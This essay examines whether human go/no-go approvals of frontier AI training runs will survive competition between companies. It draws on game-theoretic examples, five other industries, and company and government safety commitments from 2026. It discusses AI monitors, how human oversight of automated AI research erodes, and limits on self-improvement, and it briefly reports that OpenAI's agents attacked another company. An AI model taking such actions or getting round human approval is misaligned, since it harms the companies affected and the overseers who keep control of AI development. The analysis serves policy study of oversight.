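The example can just as easily end with both companies keeping the approval. In the earlier case of a fixed 60-day training run, abolishing the approvals makes research at most 6% faster, which is worth only about 3 points on the same scale, so both companies keep the approval even without a penalty. If the run shrinks to 20 days, the prize rises to about 9 and the penalty starts to matter. If it shrinks to under a week, the prize is about 27 and the penalty is too small to keep the approval in place. More capable models could also cause worse accidents. If the expected loss from an accident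 to the company that drops the approval rose from 6 to 16 while agents went from ten to twenty times human speed, the penalty of 5 would still be enough to keep the approval in place.

Companies also compete more than once. If a company drops the approval and its rival notices and follows, the company gains 4 points once and then loses 12 in every later round, compared with both keeping it. The later losses outweigh the gain as long as the next round matters at least a quarter as much as the present one. At twenty times the original speed, the next round has to matter slightly more than half as much. This kind of restraint needs no formal agreement, but companies have to be able to see which approvals their rivals have dropped, and there has to be a next round that matters enough to them. A company that expected its lead to become permanent would have no such reason to keep the approval.

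### Reasons to keep an approval that costs time

The simplest reason to keep an approval is that a bad training run wastes a lot of computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed about 895 billion dollars in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, to be spent over about two decades. That averages more than 120 million dollars a day. Suppose a flawed plan ruins 30 days of training before anyone notices. If the chips stand idle during a 3.6-day approval, the approval saves more computing than it wastes if it prevents such a failure in at least one launch out of eight. If the chips have other work in the meantime, as OpenAI's did when it restricted Astra, the approval can be worthwhile even if it prevents failures much less often. Faster agents don't weaken this argument, because the failed run wastes just as many days.

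But this argument supports checking more than it supports having a person do it. If an AI system would spot the same flaws in a few minutes, the company could get the same savings without waiting for a person. A human check is worth the delay only if the person catches something the AI would miss or hide.

Customers, insurers and investors may want a person who can answer for a decision. An insurer might charge more, or refuse cover, if nobody at a company could explain why it released a dangerous model. Large customers have some power to insist, and Anthropic had about 250 that each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. But customers mostly notice whether the product works. Few are likely to know who approved the training run behind it, or how long that person spent reviewing it. Someone can also be answerable for a decision after following an AI system's advice, so this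 pressure does more to keep a person signing off than to keep that person using their own judgment.

Outside investors will have little direct say at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. Outside shareholders could not simply vote to remove the approvals for faster research or lengthen them for more careful research.

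Staff are a more immediate check. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the open statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Pistillo and colleagues list among recent calls to pace AI development. A company whose best researchers can move to a rival within weeks has to take their objections seriously. But signing a joint statement is much easier than resigning over one company's approval rule. Kulveit and colleagues also expect workers in general to lose bargaining power as AI becomes able to replace them, and this could happen early at a company that is automating its own researchers.

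A company with a clear lead can accept the delay an approval causes. In the version of the race model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. If the lead is large enough, the leading team takes full precautions and still wins. But no company seemed to have such a lead in late 2026. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed.

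Finally, the main limit on progress may be computing power rather than approvals. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with OpenAI's Noam Brown for the estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. A company that is short of chips gains little from getting an approval three days sooner. This is the most convincing explanation of why companies have kept their go/no-go approvals so far, but it applies only while training runs are long and chips are scarce.

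### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known general argument against this kind of inevitability is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. In their view, companies and governments choose how much control people keep.

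They also doubt that careless companies usually win. An AI system that its owner can't control is often too unreliable to be worth using, and companies that cause visible accidents can lose customers and permits. Self-driving cars are one of their examples of an industry where safety has been good for business. They accept that competition can also reward carelessness, as it did among social media companies, and conclude that each industry needs rules suited to it.

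This is a good reason not to assume that approvals will inevitably disappear, but parts of it don't apply well to frontier companies. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly because they have to change their procedures and retrain their staff, and this protects human roles. A frontier company builds the agents and can start using them the same day, and the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic has already risen quickly.

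The market's response to accidents may also be weaker for AI research. When a driverless car hits someone, everybody can see which company was responsible. A flaw in how a company trained its model might take a year to show, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice and changed its approval process. Such harm looks more like that of social media, which is also slow to appear and hard to trace. An accident does the most to protect an approval when it happens soon after somebody skips the approval and investigators can trace it to that decision.

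In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" doesn't mean small or predictable. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which they wrote with people who worked on the AI 2027 scenario and others, the two camps agreed that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to match people across the board would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument doesn't cover that case, and the world gets closer to it as more steps become reserved, because a reserved step is by definition one that an AI system could do as well as a person. Their recommendation to keep people in charge would still apply, but companies may or may not follow it.

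### What companies have done so far

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its commitments because of competition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the company's safety policy has treated rivals since 2023, and a statement from June 2026 adds to that history.

| Version or date | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| First version, September 2023 | Pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, with exceptions only in an "extreme emergency" |
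| Second version | Possibly lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Third version, February 2026 | Keep its existing protections, and adopt much stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Statement of June 2026 | Expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same |

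In its June statement, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduces, Anthropic only wanted the world to have the option of an industrywide pause, though Fortune (2026) described the company as urging one. The day before, OpenAI had argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

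Anthropic's policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry that, as Zinner reports, it "cannot commit to following" alone. As Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing, Anthropic will not slow down by itself and is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies have good reasons to describe competition as fierce when they explain a weaker promise, and a share filing is supposed to list everything that might go wrong. Still, in these formal statements, the people who would have to decide whether to keep an approval accept the main premise of the argument that approvals will erode.

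One of the changes in February directly concerns AI research. Once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of progress. At that point, the company promises to pursue certain safety goals, but the policy now only recommends that the industry make a strong argument against catastrophic harm.

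Williams and Freund offer a less worrying explanation for much of this. The old promise to pause always had an escape clause, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that it had reached the old thresholds, since doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a halt. If they are right, the February revision mostly revealed how weak the promise already was. The revision also kept the protections that were already in place.

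None of these revisions removed a person from a go/no-go decision. The February version even added a requirement that the board and the Trust approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on a comparison with competitors. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could easily have gone further and required the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability. So far, competition has changed the standard that approvers apply much more than who approves. An executive who once had to refuse if the risk was too high may now be able to approve because rivals are taking the same risk, so the approval takes as long as before but prevents less.

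Review of everyday work has changed much faster. People now read only a tiny fraction of what agents do, and Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that teams may accept code changes that "they don't fully understand". The difference fits the two-company example. Reading everything would constantly hold up the agents, so a company gains a lot of speed by stopping, whereas approving a few decisions a year has caused little delay. This supports the argument for erosion, because it suggests that companies drop human steps when these start to cause long delays. But AI capability also explains some of the change, because AI monitors can find certain problems in millions of transcripts that no human team could read.

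Companies have also kept or added restrictions to their own disadvantage. OpenAI held back parts of its research in the summer of 2026, though only after its agents had attacked another company, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, the US Department of War alleges that Anthropic is unwilling to provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That shows some willingness to displease a powerful customer, but it is weaker evidence about approvals in research, because refusing a use of a finished model doesn't slow work on the next one.

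Companies that copy each other can add precautions as well as drop them. After Anthropic published the first policy of its kind, eleven other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. Long delays make the second condition harder to meet, so this promise would probably help least with the approvals that hold up research longest. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but leave out the new reports and safety goals it published alongside them.

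### Evidence that would count against each side

If a go/no-go approval survives while taking up 2% of the research time, that is weak evidence for either side, since both expect it to survive. The argument that approvals erode would be much weaker if a company kept one for a year after it had grown to a fifth of the research cycle, and stayed at the frontier even though a rival had dropped its own. The approver would also have to be still catching planted flaws, to show that the approval was real. It would also count against erosion if a company dropped an approval and restored it after losing customers or staff, or if a company with a clear lead used that lead to spend longer on its decisions.

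The case for keeping approvals would weaken if a company let an AI system approve a large training run, gave speed as the reason, and met no serious objection from customers, insurers or employees. It would weaken further if competitors did the same within months. Approvals could also fail less visibly. A person might still approve every run, but spend less time on each as the agents got faster, going from days to hours to minutes, and catch a smaller share of the problems.

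Some events would be ambiguous. If a company hands a decision to its model after finding that the model decides better than its executives, it may have ended a capability bottleneck rather than given in to pressure from rivals. A pause after a security breach shows that a company will stop when it has just been harmed, which is easier than stopping because harm is possible.

Pistillo and colleagues also report that frontier companies expect to start running AI research without any human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If agents can do all of the work by then and people still make the go/no-go decisions, competition will have proved weaker than the argument for erosion assumes, provided that the approvals still take long enough to put the companies at a disadvantage.

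## What became of reserved human roles in five other industries

Human approvals have so far delayed frontier companies little, so AI research offers few tests of whether such approvals survive competition. People in older industries have been deciding for longer whether to keep human roles. Lift operators have almost vanished, while airliners still fly with two pilots. In breast screening, share trading and robotaxis, people have given up some decisions and kept others. These five cases show how reserved roles end and what has kept them going, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often such roles survive.

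### Lift operators

Lift operators in busy office buildings probably kept their jobs for much less than fifty years after machines could do the work, because engineers automated it in pieces. Henn (2015), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, dates the automatic lift to about 1900 and says the public took more than fifty years to become comfortable with it. According to The Health Care Blog, push buttons arrived in 1892, electronic signal control in 1924 and automatic doors in 1948, and the first operatorless lift went into a Dallas office building in 1950. Both accounts can be right if the early automatic lifts ran mainly in small buildings. *The Same as It Was*, in the trade journal Elevator World, gives two reasons why operators stayed on: lifts still needed them for some essential operations, and they made passengers feel safe. So until about 1950, large lifts had operators partly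 because machines could not yet do the whole job.

Passengers did fear lifts without operators, though. According to the lift historian Lee Gray, quoted in Gizmodo, early passengers would step in, look around and walk straight out again to find the operator. The industry responded by adding a recorded voice and a big red stop button, which let passengers interrupt the lift but not run it.

Unions defended lift operators' jobs, but their strikes probably hastened the end of those jobs. In July 1943, 250 operators and mechanics walked out at Rockefeller Center, according to a newspaper clipping in Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Walk as Strike Ties Up All Rockefeller Center Elevators*. They stopped all 195 lifts just as most of the 28,000 people who worked there were about to go home. Two years later, New York building workers voted by 6,780 to 199 to strike at 5,000 Manhattan buildings, as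 Keller reported in *Trade Union Notes* (1945). That year's strike kept 1.5 million office workers from getting to their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes, according to Gizmodo. Operators hardly slowed lifts on an ordinary day, but a few hundred of them could shut down an office district by striking, which gave owners a reason to buy automatic lifts.

Once such lifts were on sale, operators' jobs disappeared quickly. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in a news report that Realtime1960s has reposted. That is a fall of about 9% a year. Riders' distrust was supposed to protect these jobs, but most were gone by 1963, when some riders were still frightened. The report describes young women who wouldn't board an empty lift. Owners could do without operators as long as passengers kept riding, even if they were uncomfortable.

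Older lifts had a gap between the car and the floor, and an operator might not have been able to stop in time if somebody fell. The industry added bumpers and an automatic stop before it removed the operator, so much of the improvement in safety came from devices that would have helped with or without an operator.

### Airline cockpits

Large passenger jets must have two pilots. Many airliners also carried a flight engineer until manufacturers automated that job in the 1980s. Automation can now do much of the pilots' work too. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands just above the controls. Airbus finished those tests in 2020.

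Since 2021, a research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined two ways of flying with fewer pilots. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots take off and land together, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot handles the whole flight. The project reported in June 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, neither arrangement could be sufficiently shown to be as safe as today's two-pilot crews. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as a pilot becoming incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and having no second pilot to check the first.

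AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations, so it has not ruled them out. A redesigned cockpit might change its position. The second pilot therefore also remains partly because of limits in the technology, since a plane that can land itself on a clear day may not cope alone with an engine fire and an unconscious captain.

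The second pilot's role has lasted largely because those who wanted smaller crews had to show that they were equally safe, without anyone having to show that a single pilot is dangerous. The same rule binds every competing airline. The second pilot also adds no time to a flight, so an airline would save only a salary by dropping one.

While airlines must carry two pilots, nobody can collect a record of ordinary passenger flights with one, so the case for changing the rule has to rest on simulators, analysis and trials.

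### Breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this routine or AI-supported reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

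The full results came out in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer, so the extra detection did not come from more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In the interim results, radiologists with AI had 44.2% less reading to do.

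A person still read every examination in the trial. If each one used to need two readings, a 44.2% cut implies that about 88% lost their second reader. Amdahl's law also applies here, because the reading can fall by at most half while someone has to look at every image, so the Swedish programme got most of the saving its rule allowed.

The remaining human reader may be less necessary than it looks, and so closer to a reserved step. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial described in the same 2026 review, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). However, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI generally finds more cancers than radiologists do but is slightly worse at clearing healthy women, so a human reader could still be worth having.

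Health services have begun to change their practice, but unevenly. Denmark's Capital Region has let a single radiologist read low-risk examinations since late 2021. A before-and-after comparison there found that the reading workload fell by 34% and false positives by 32%. The expert-panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites both figures in support of AI. Germany's programme still required two independent radiologists in January 2025, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. European guidelines also recommend double reading, although *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it. The Swedish results give these services a good reason to change their rules, but each service has to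 make that decision itself.

A service can also change the human role without changing the rule, by updating its software. In a comparison of two versions of the Swedish trial's software, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under the trial's rule, the update would halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist looked at, from about 13% to 6.5%, though a worse update could double that share.

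### Share trading

Brokers once handled share orders one at a time. By 2012 their computers could send more than a thousand a second, and having a person approve each one would have meant giving up the speed customers were paying for. Brokers came to rely on automatic limits instead of people to stop bad orders.

Such limits failed at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, Knight's staff incorrectly installed new code in its order router in late July. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered an old, defective function that didn't register when an order had been filled. Over the next 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News quotes the SEC's finding that Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15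 billion of others. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Staff at Knight had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent them 97 emails before the market opened. The emails all referred to the router and identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the orders kept going out while technicians searched for the fault. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight's risk-monitoring tool couldn't stop orders automatically when the firm passed its own limits. A simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the problem almost at once.

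The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required better controls. The SEC introduced it partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, which was faster. It requires every broker with market access to have controls that block orders above preset limits, and the chief executive must certify each year that those controls comply. This moved the human sign-off from the order to the system that checks orders. Knight's 2012 certification didn't state that its controls complied, and the SEC later cited this among the firm's violations.

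Knight paid a fine of $12 million, under 3% of what it had lost. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports. A slow human approver would have stopped this accident, but brokers responded to the speed of trading with faster limits instead of going back to approving orders by hand.

### Robotaxis

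Some robotaxis have a safety driver, who sits in the car ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began running minivans in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel in October 2017, but took three more years to offer such rides to the public. During 2020, only 5–10% of its rides were fully driverless, and those were limited to a small group who had signed confidentiality agreements. When the company opened the service to everyone in Phoenix that October, Waymo (2020) also announced that trained operators would return to some cars later in the year, to add capacity and cover a larger area. Waymo removed drivers one area at a time and was willing to bring them back where that helped.

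The safety record since then is good. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. By Waymo's count, they were in about three crashes that caused serious injury, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. This is the company's own analysis, although it draws on crashes that operators must report to the federal government. It compares the cars with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show whether a safety driver in the car would have prevented any of the three crashes. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had problems.

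Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone near San Francisco, and a day later one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state starting 11 November, as Popa reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all the other cities it serves. It still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

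California can act this quickly because a company needs its permission to remove the driver. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That distance is too short to show much about serious accidents. At the human crash rate in Waymo's figures, a car ten times as dangerous as an average driver would have a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without seriously injuring anyone. The state therefore also requires a structured safety case, and it can later restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive.

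Texas has been far more permissive. It has required state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles only since 28 May 2026, and operators certify their own compliance, according to The Dallas Express. Tesla started its service there in June 2025 with a human monitor in the front seat of each car. Electrek, a trade site that is harshly critical of the launch, reported that Elon Musk repeatedly promised that autumn to remove the monitors by the end of the year. Tesla began offering rides without them in January 2026, in only "a few" cars. Tesla presumably kept the monitors because it doubted the software, since it had no permit to wait for and Musk was impatient to remove them.

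The position in late 2026 varies by company and place:

| Service | Who is in the car | What governs the driver's removal |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, several US cities | Nobody on ordinary streets, while freeway rides are paused | State permits in California, company choice on freeways elsewhere |
| Tesla, at least six US cities | No monitor in part of the fleet, which had passed a million such miles by September | Mostly company choice |
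| Uber, Nuro and Lucid, San Francisco Bay Area | Nobody in test cars since November, with public rides planned for early 2027 | A state permit, then company choice |
| Uber and Wayve, London | A licensed driver in every car | The type of licence the companies chose |

The last two services show that companies sometimes keep a driver after the law stops requiring one. In May 2026, California gave Nuro its permit to test this model without a driver, but the company waited six more months to do so, according to Faisal (2026) in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*. In London, companies have been able to apply for driverless trials since 15 May. But when Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in September, they used an older kind of taxi licence that requires a driver, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. No operator had completed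 even the first stage of the city's new permit process.

### Comparing the five

| Role | Who could end it | Could rivals do without it? | When failures showed | How much the person slowed the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | Building owners, against union resistance | Yes | At once | Hardly, except during strikes | Nearly gone |
| Second airline pilot | Regulators | No | At once, with an official investigation | Not at all | Survives |
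| Second reader of mammograms | Health services | Public programmes have few rivals | Months or years later | A lot, since it doubled the reading | Limited to high-risk cases in some places |
| Approver of single share orders | Each broker | Yes | Within minutes | Enormously | Gone, with automatic limits in its place |
| Robotaxi safety driver | The company, with a permit in some places | Partly, by choosing where to operate | Within days | Not during a ride, but every car needed one | Ending place by place |

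The difficulty of keeping a person in the role explains these outcomes better than competition does. Screening programmes hardly compete with one another, yet some have dropped the second reader for most women because radiologists are scarce. Competition to be fastest decided the outcome only in share trading. Human review in AI research could therefore erode even if a company had no competitors, because a company overwhelmed by its own agents' output would still want to read less of it.

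When the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove the person, a role lasts until somebody can supply the proof. California and EASA both ask for evidence first. Waymo could build up a record street by street, but researchers studying smaller cockpit crews couldn't show that such crews were equally safe. A frontier company's largest training runs happen too rarely to provide such a record, so a similar burden of proof could keep people in charge of them for a long time. At present, though, a company usually has to convince only itself before handing such a decision to AI.

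The roles that came back were also narrower than the ones that had disappeared. California's order covers only driverless cars on freeways, so in effect it restored the driver only there. The market access rule restored checks that some brokers had dropped, but those checks were automatic. In both cases, a public authority could impose the change on companies that would have preferred to avoid it.

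### Where AI research is different

The routine actions of AI agents are most like share orders, and Anthropic already relies on an automatic monitor to block the risky ones. Knight's experience suggests testing whether a warning stops anything, since its staff had plenty of warnings. An automatic limit would work much less well for go/no-go decisions on training runs. A broker can set its limit as a sum of money, but nobody has a comparable number for how dangerous a training run is.

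The Swedish screening trial used a method worth copying at AI companies. It compared the old division of labour with the new one before health services widely adopted the change, with tens of thousands of women in each group and a clear way to find out later who had cancer. A company could test code review in the same way by randomly assigning changes to one reviewer or two and counting the faults that emerged, but its go/no-go decisions are too rare for such a trial.

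Lift passengers and taxi riders could refuse to get in, which gave manufacturers and operators a reason to go slowly even when no law did. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no such choice, because they may not be the company's customers. Airline pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a broker loses its own money when its software fails. A frontier AI company would bear only part of the damage from a disaster.

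Secrecy is a larger difference, because outsiders can hardly demand that a company restore a human role if they don't know it has gone. A passenger can see that the driver's seat is empty, but nobody outside a frontier company could tell if an AI system started approving the company's training runs. Failures are harder to see too. California's ban took effect six days after the first November incident, and the order was public within another week. OpenAI's research pause in the summer of 2026 became public only about four weeks after the security breach behind it, and the company controlled what it disclosed.

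A lead may also compound in AI research in a way that it didn't in the other cases, because better models help to build the next ones. An owner who replaced lift operators in 1950 saved on wages, but the savings did not make the next lift any better. Robotaxi companies do learn from the miles they drive, yet Tesla could enter the market long after Waymo.

Suppose two companies start level and one becomes 20% faster by dropping its approvals. If progress doesn't compound, then after two years the faster company has done 28.8 months' worth of research at the original pace and its rival has done 24, a gap of 4.8. If instead each month's worth of progress raises a company's pace by 5% of its starting level, the faster company has done about 64 months' worth after two years and its rival 46, a gap of 18. In both cases, the rival reaches the leader's two-year position 4.8 months after the leader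 does.

Compounding therefore doesn't by itself make a lead permanent, but it does mean that each month of delay represents more progress. That matters if the leader can use a temporary advantage to shut out its rivals, by taking their customers and chips or by more harmful means. If it can't, a company that keeps human approvals falls behind by months, much as an airline would if its rivals were allowed to fly with one pilot first. Building owners who kept their lift operators longest lost even less, because they could buy the same automatic lifts as everyone else whenever they changed their minds.

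## Agreements to keep people in charge of the same decisions

A company that is the only one to keep human approvals loses time to every rival that drops them. If they all agree to keep the same approvals, they all wait and none falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to slowing AI development as a whole.

Such an agreement needs a list of decisions that every company would interpret the same way, a way to check that people really make them, and a penalty for breaking the rule. Better checking allows a smaller penalty. In the earlier two-company example, suppose each company promises to keep its human approval but may drop it as soon as it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats earns 54 points if nobody notices and 38 if its rival notices at once, compared with 50 for keeping its word. Cheating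 therefore earns less on average than keeping the promise once the chance of getting caught exceeds 25%. When agents work twenty times faster than people, the gain from cheating is larger and the chance has to exceed 54%.

Fines alone would have to be very large to deter cheating. If the rival never responds and a cheat has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed 40 points to outweigh a gain of 4. At twenty times human speed, it has to exceed 140 points, almost three times what the company expects to earn.

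### What companies and governments have proposed

The 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, comes closest to a rule about approvals. As quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, it would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless they have "explicit human approval and assistance". That sentence doesn't mention accountability, but *Comprehension Audits* argues that organisations can't meaningfully comply unless people understand the work and answer for it. The word "assistance" gives this reading some support, because an executive who merely signs off on a successor that agents designed, built and tested has approved it but hardly assisted. However, the scientists had no power over any company, and the sentence doesn't include a way to check compliance or a penalty.

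In June 2026, Anthropic in effect offered to slow or pause AI development if its main rivals verifiably did the same. The company argued that society and safety research might struggle to keep up with AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). A pause would delay whole models without reserving any particular decision for people. The offer also depends on a verification method that doesn't exist yet. Until it does, rivals can't meet the condition, and Anthropic can continue development without contradicting its statement.

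Less than eight weeks later, employees of the frontier companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build such methods. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, called them the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They argued that competition discourages any company or country from acting alone. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed within a day or so (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement binds nobody and reserves no decision for people, but its signatories asked for the part that Anthropic's offer lacks.

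The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these documents that commits companies to anything specific. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

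- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

None of these layers requires a person to make a go/no-go decision. A company could let an AI system approve every training run and still satisfy all four, as long as its controls worked and its directors received their reports.

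The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, so the committee may have little to review at first. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

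An audit can also be narrower than it sounds. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits* points out that this standard covers whether management processes exist, but not whether the staff understand the work. An accord auditor could likewise check thoroughly that processes exist without ever asking who decided to start a training run.

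Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text leaves room for Congress to act later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

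The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with other governments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Because the G20 includes China, the plan has a wider reach than the White House accord. But governments still have to negotiate which decisions people would keep, who would do the checks and whether any of it would bind companies.

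### Limiting the models instead

In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, whoever approves the models. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal also doesn't say who would decide to pass a limit, which would be one of the most important go/no-go decisions a company could make.

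OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way of measuring progress towards such limits eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, its loss and perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

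A model that gave every correct word a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. At 20%, its perplexity would be 5. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so that stage can improve a model a great deal without changing its measured loss.

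Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. I expect a smaller effect, because companies would move chips and researchers to training that the limit didn't cover, much as OpenAI's computing moved to other models when it restricted Astra.

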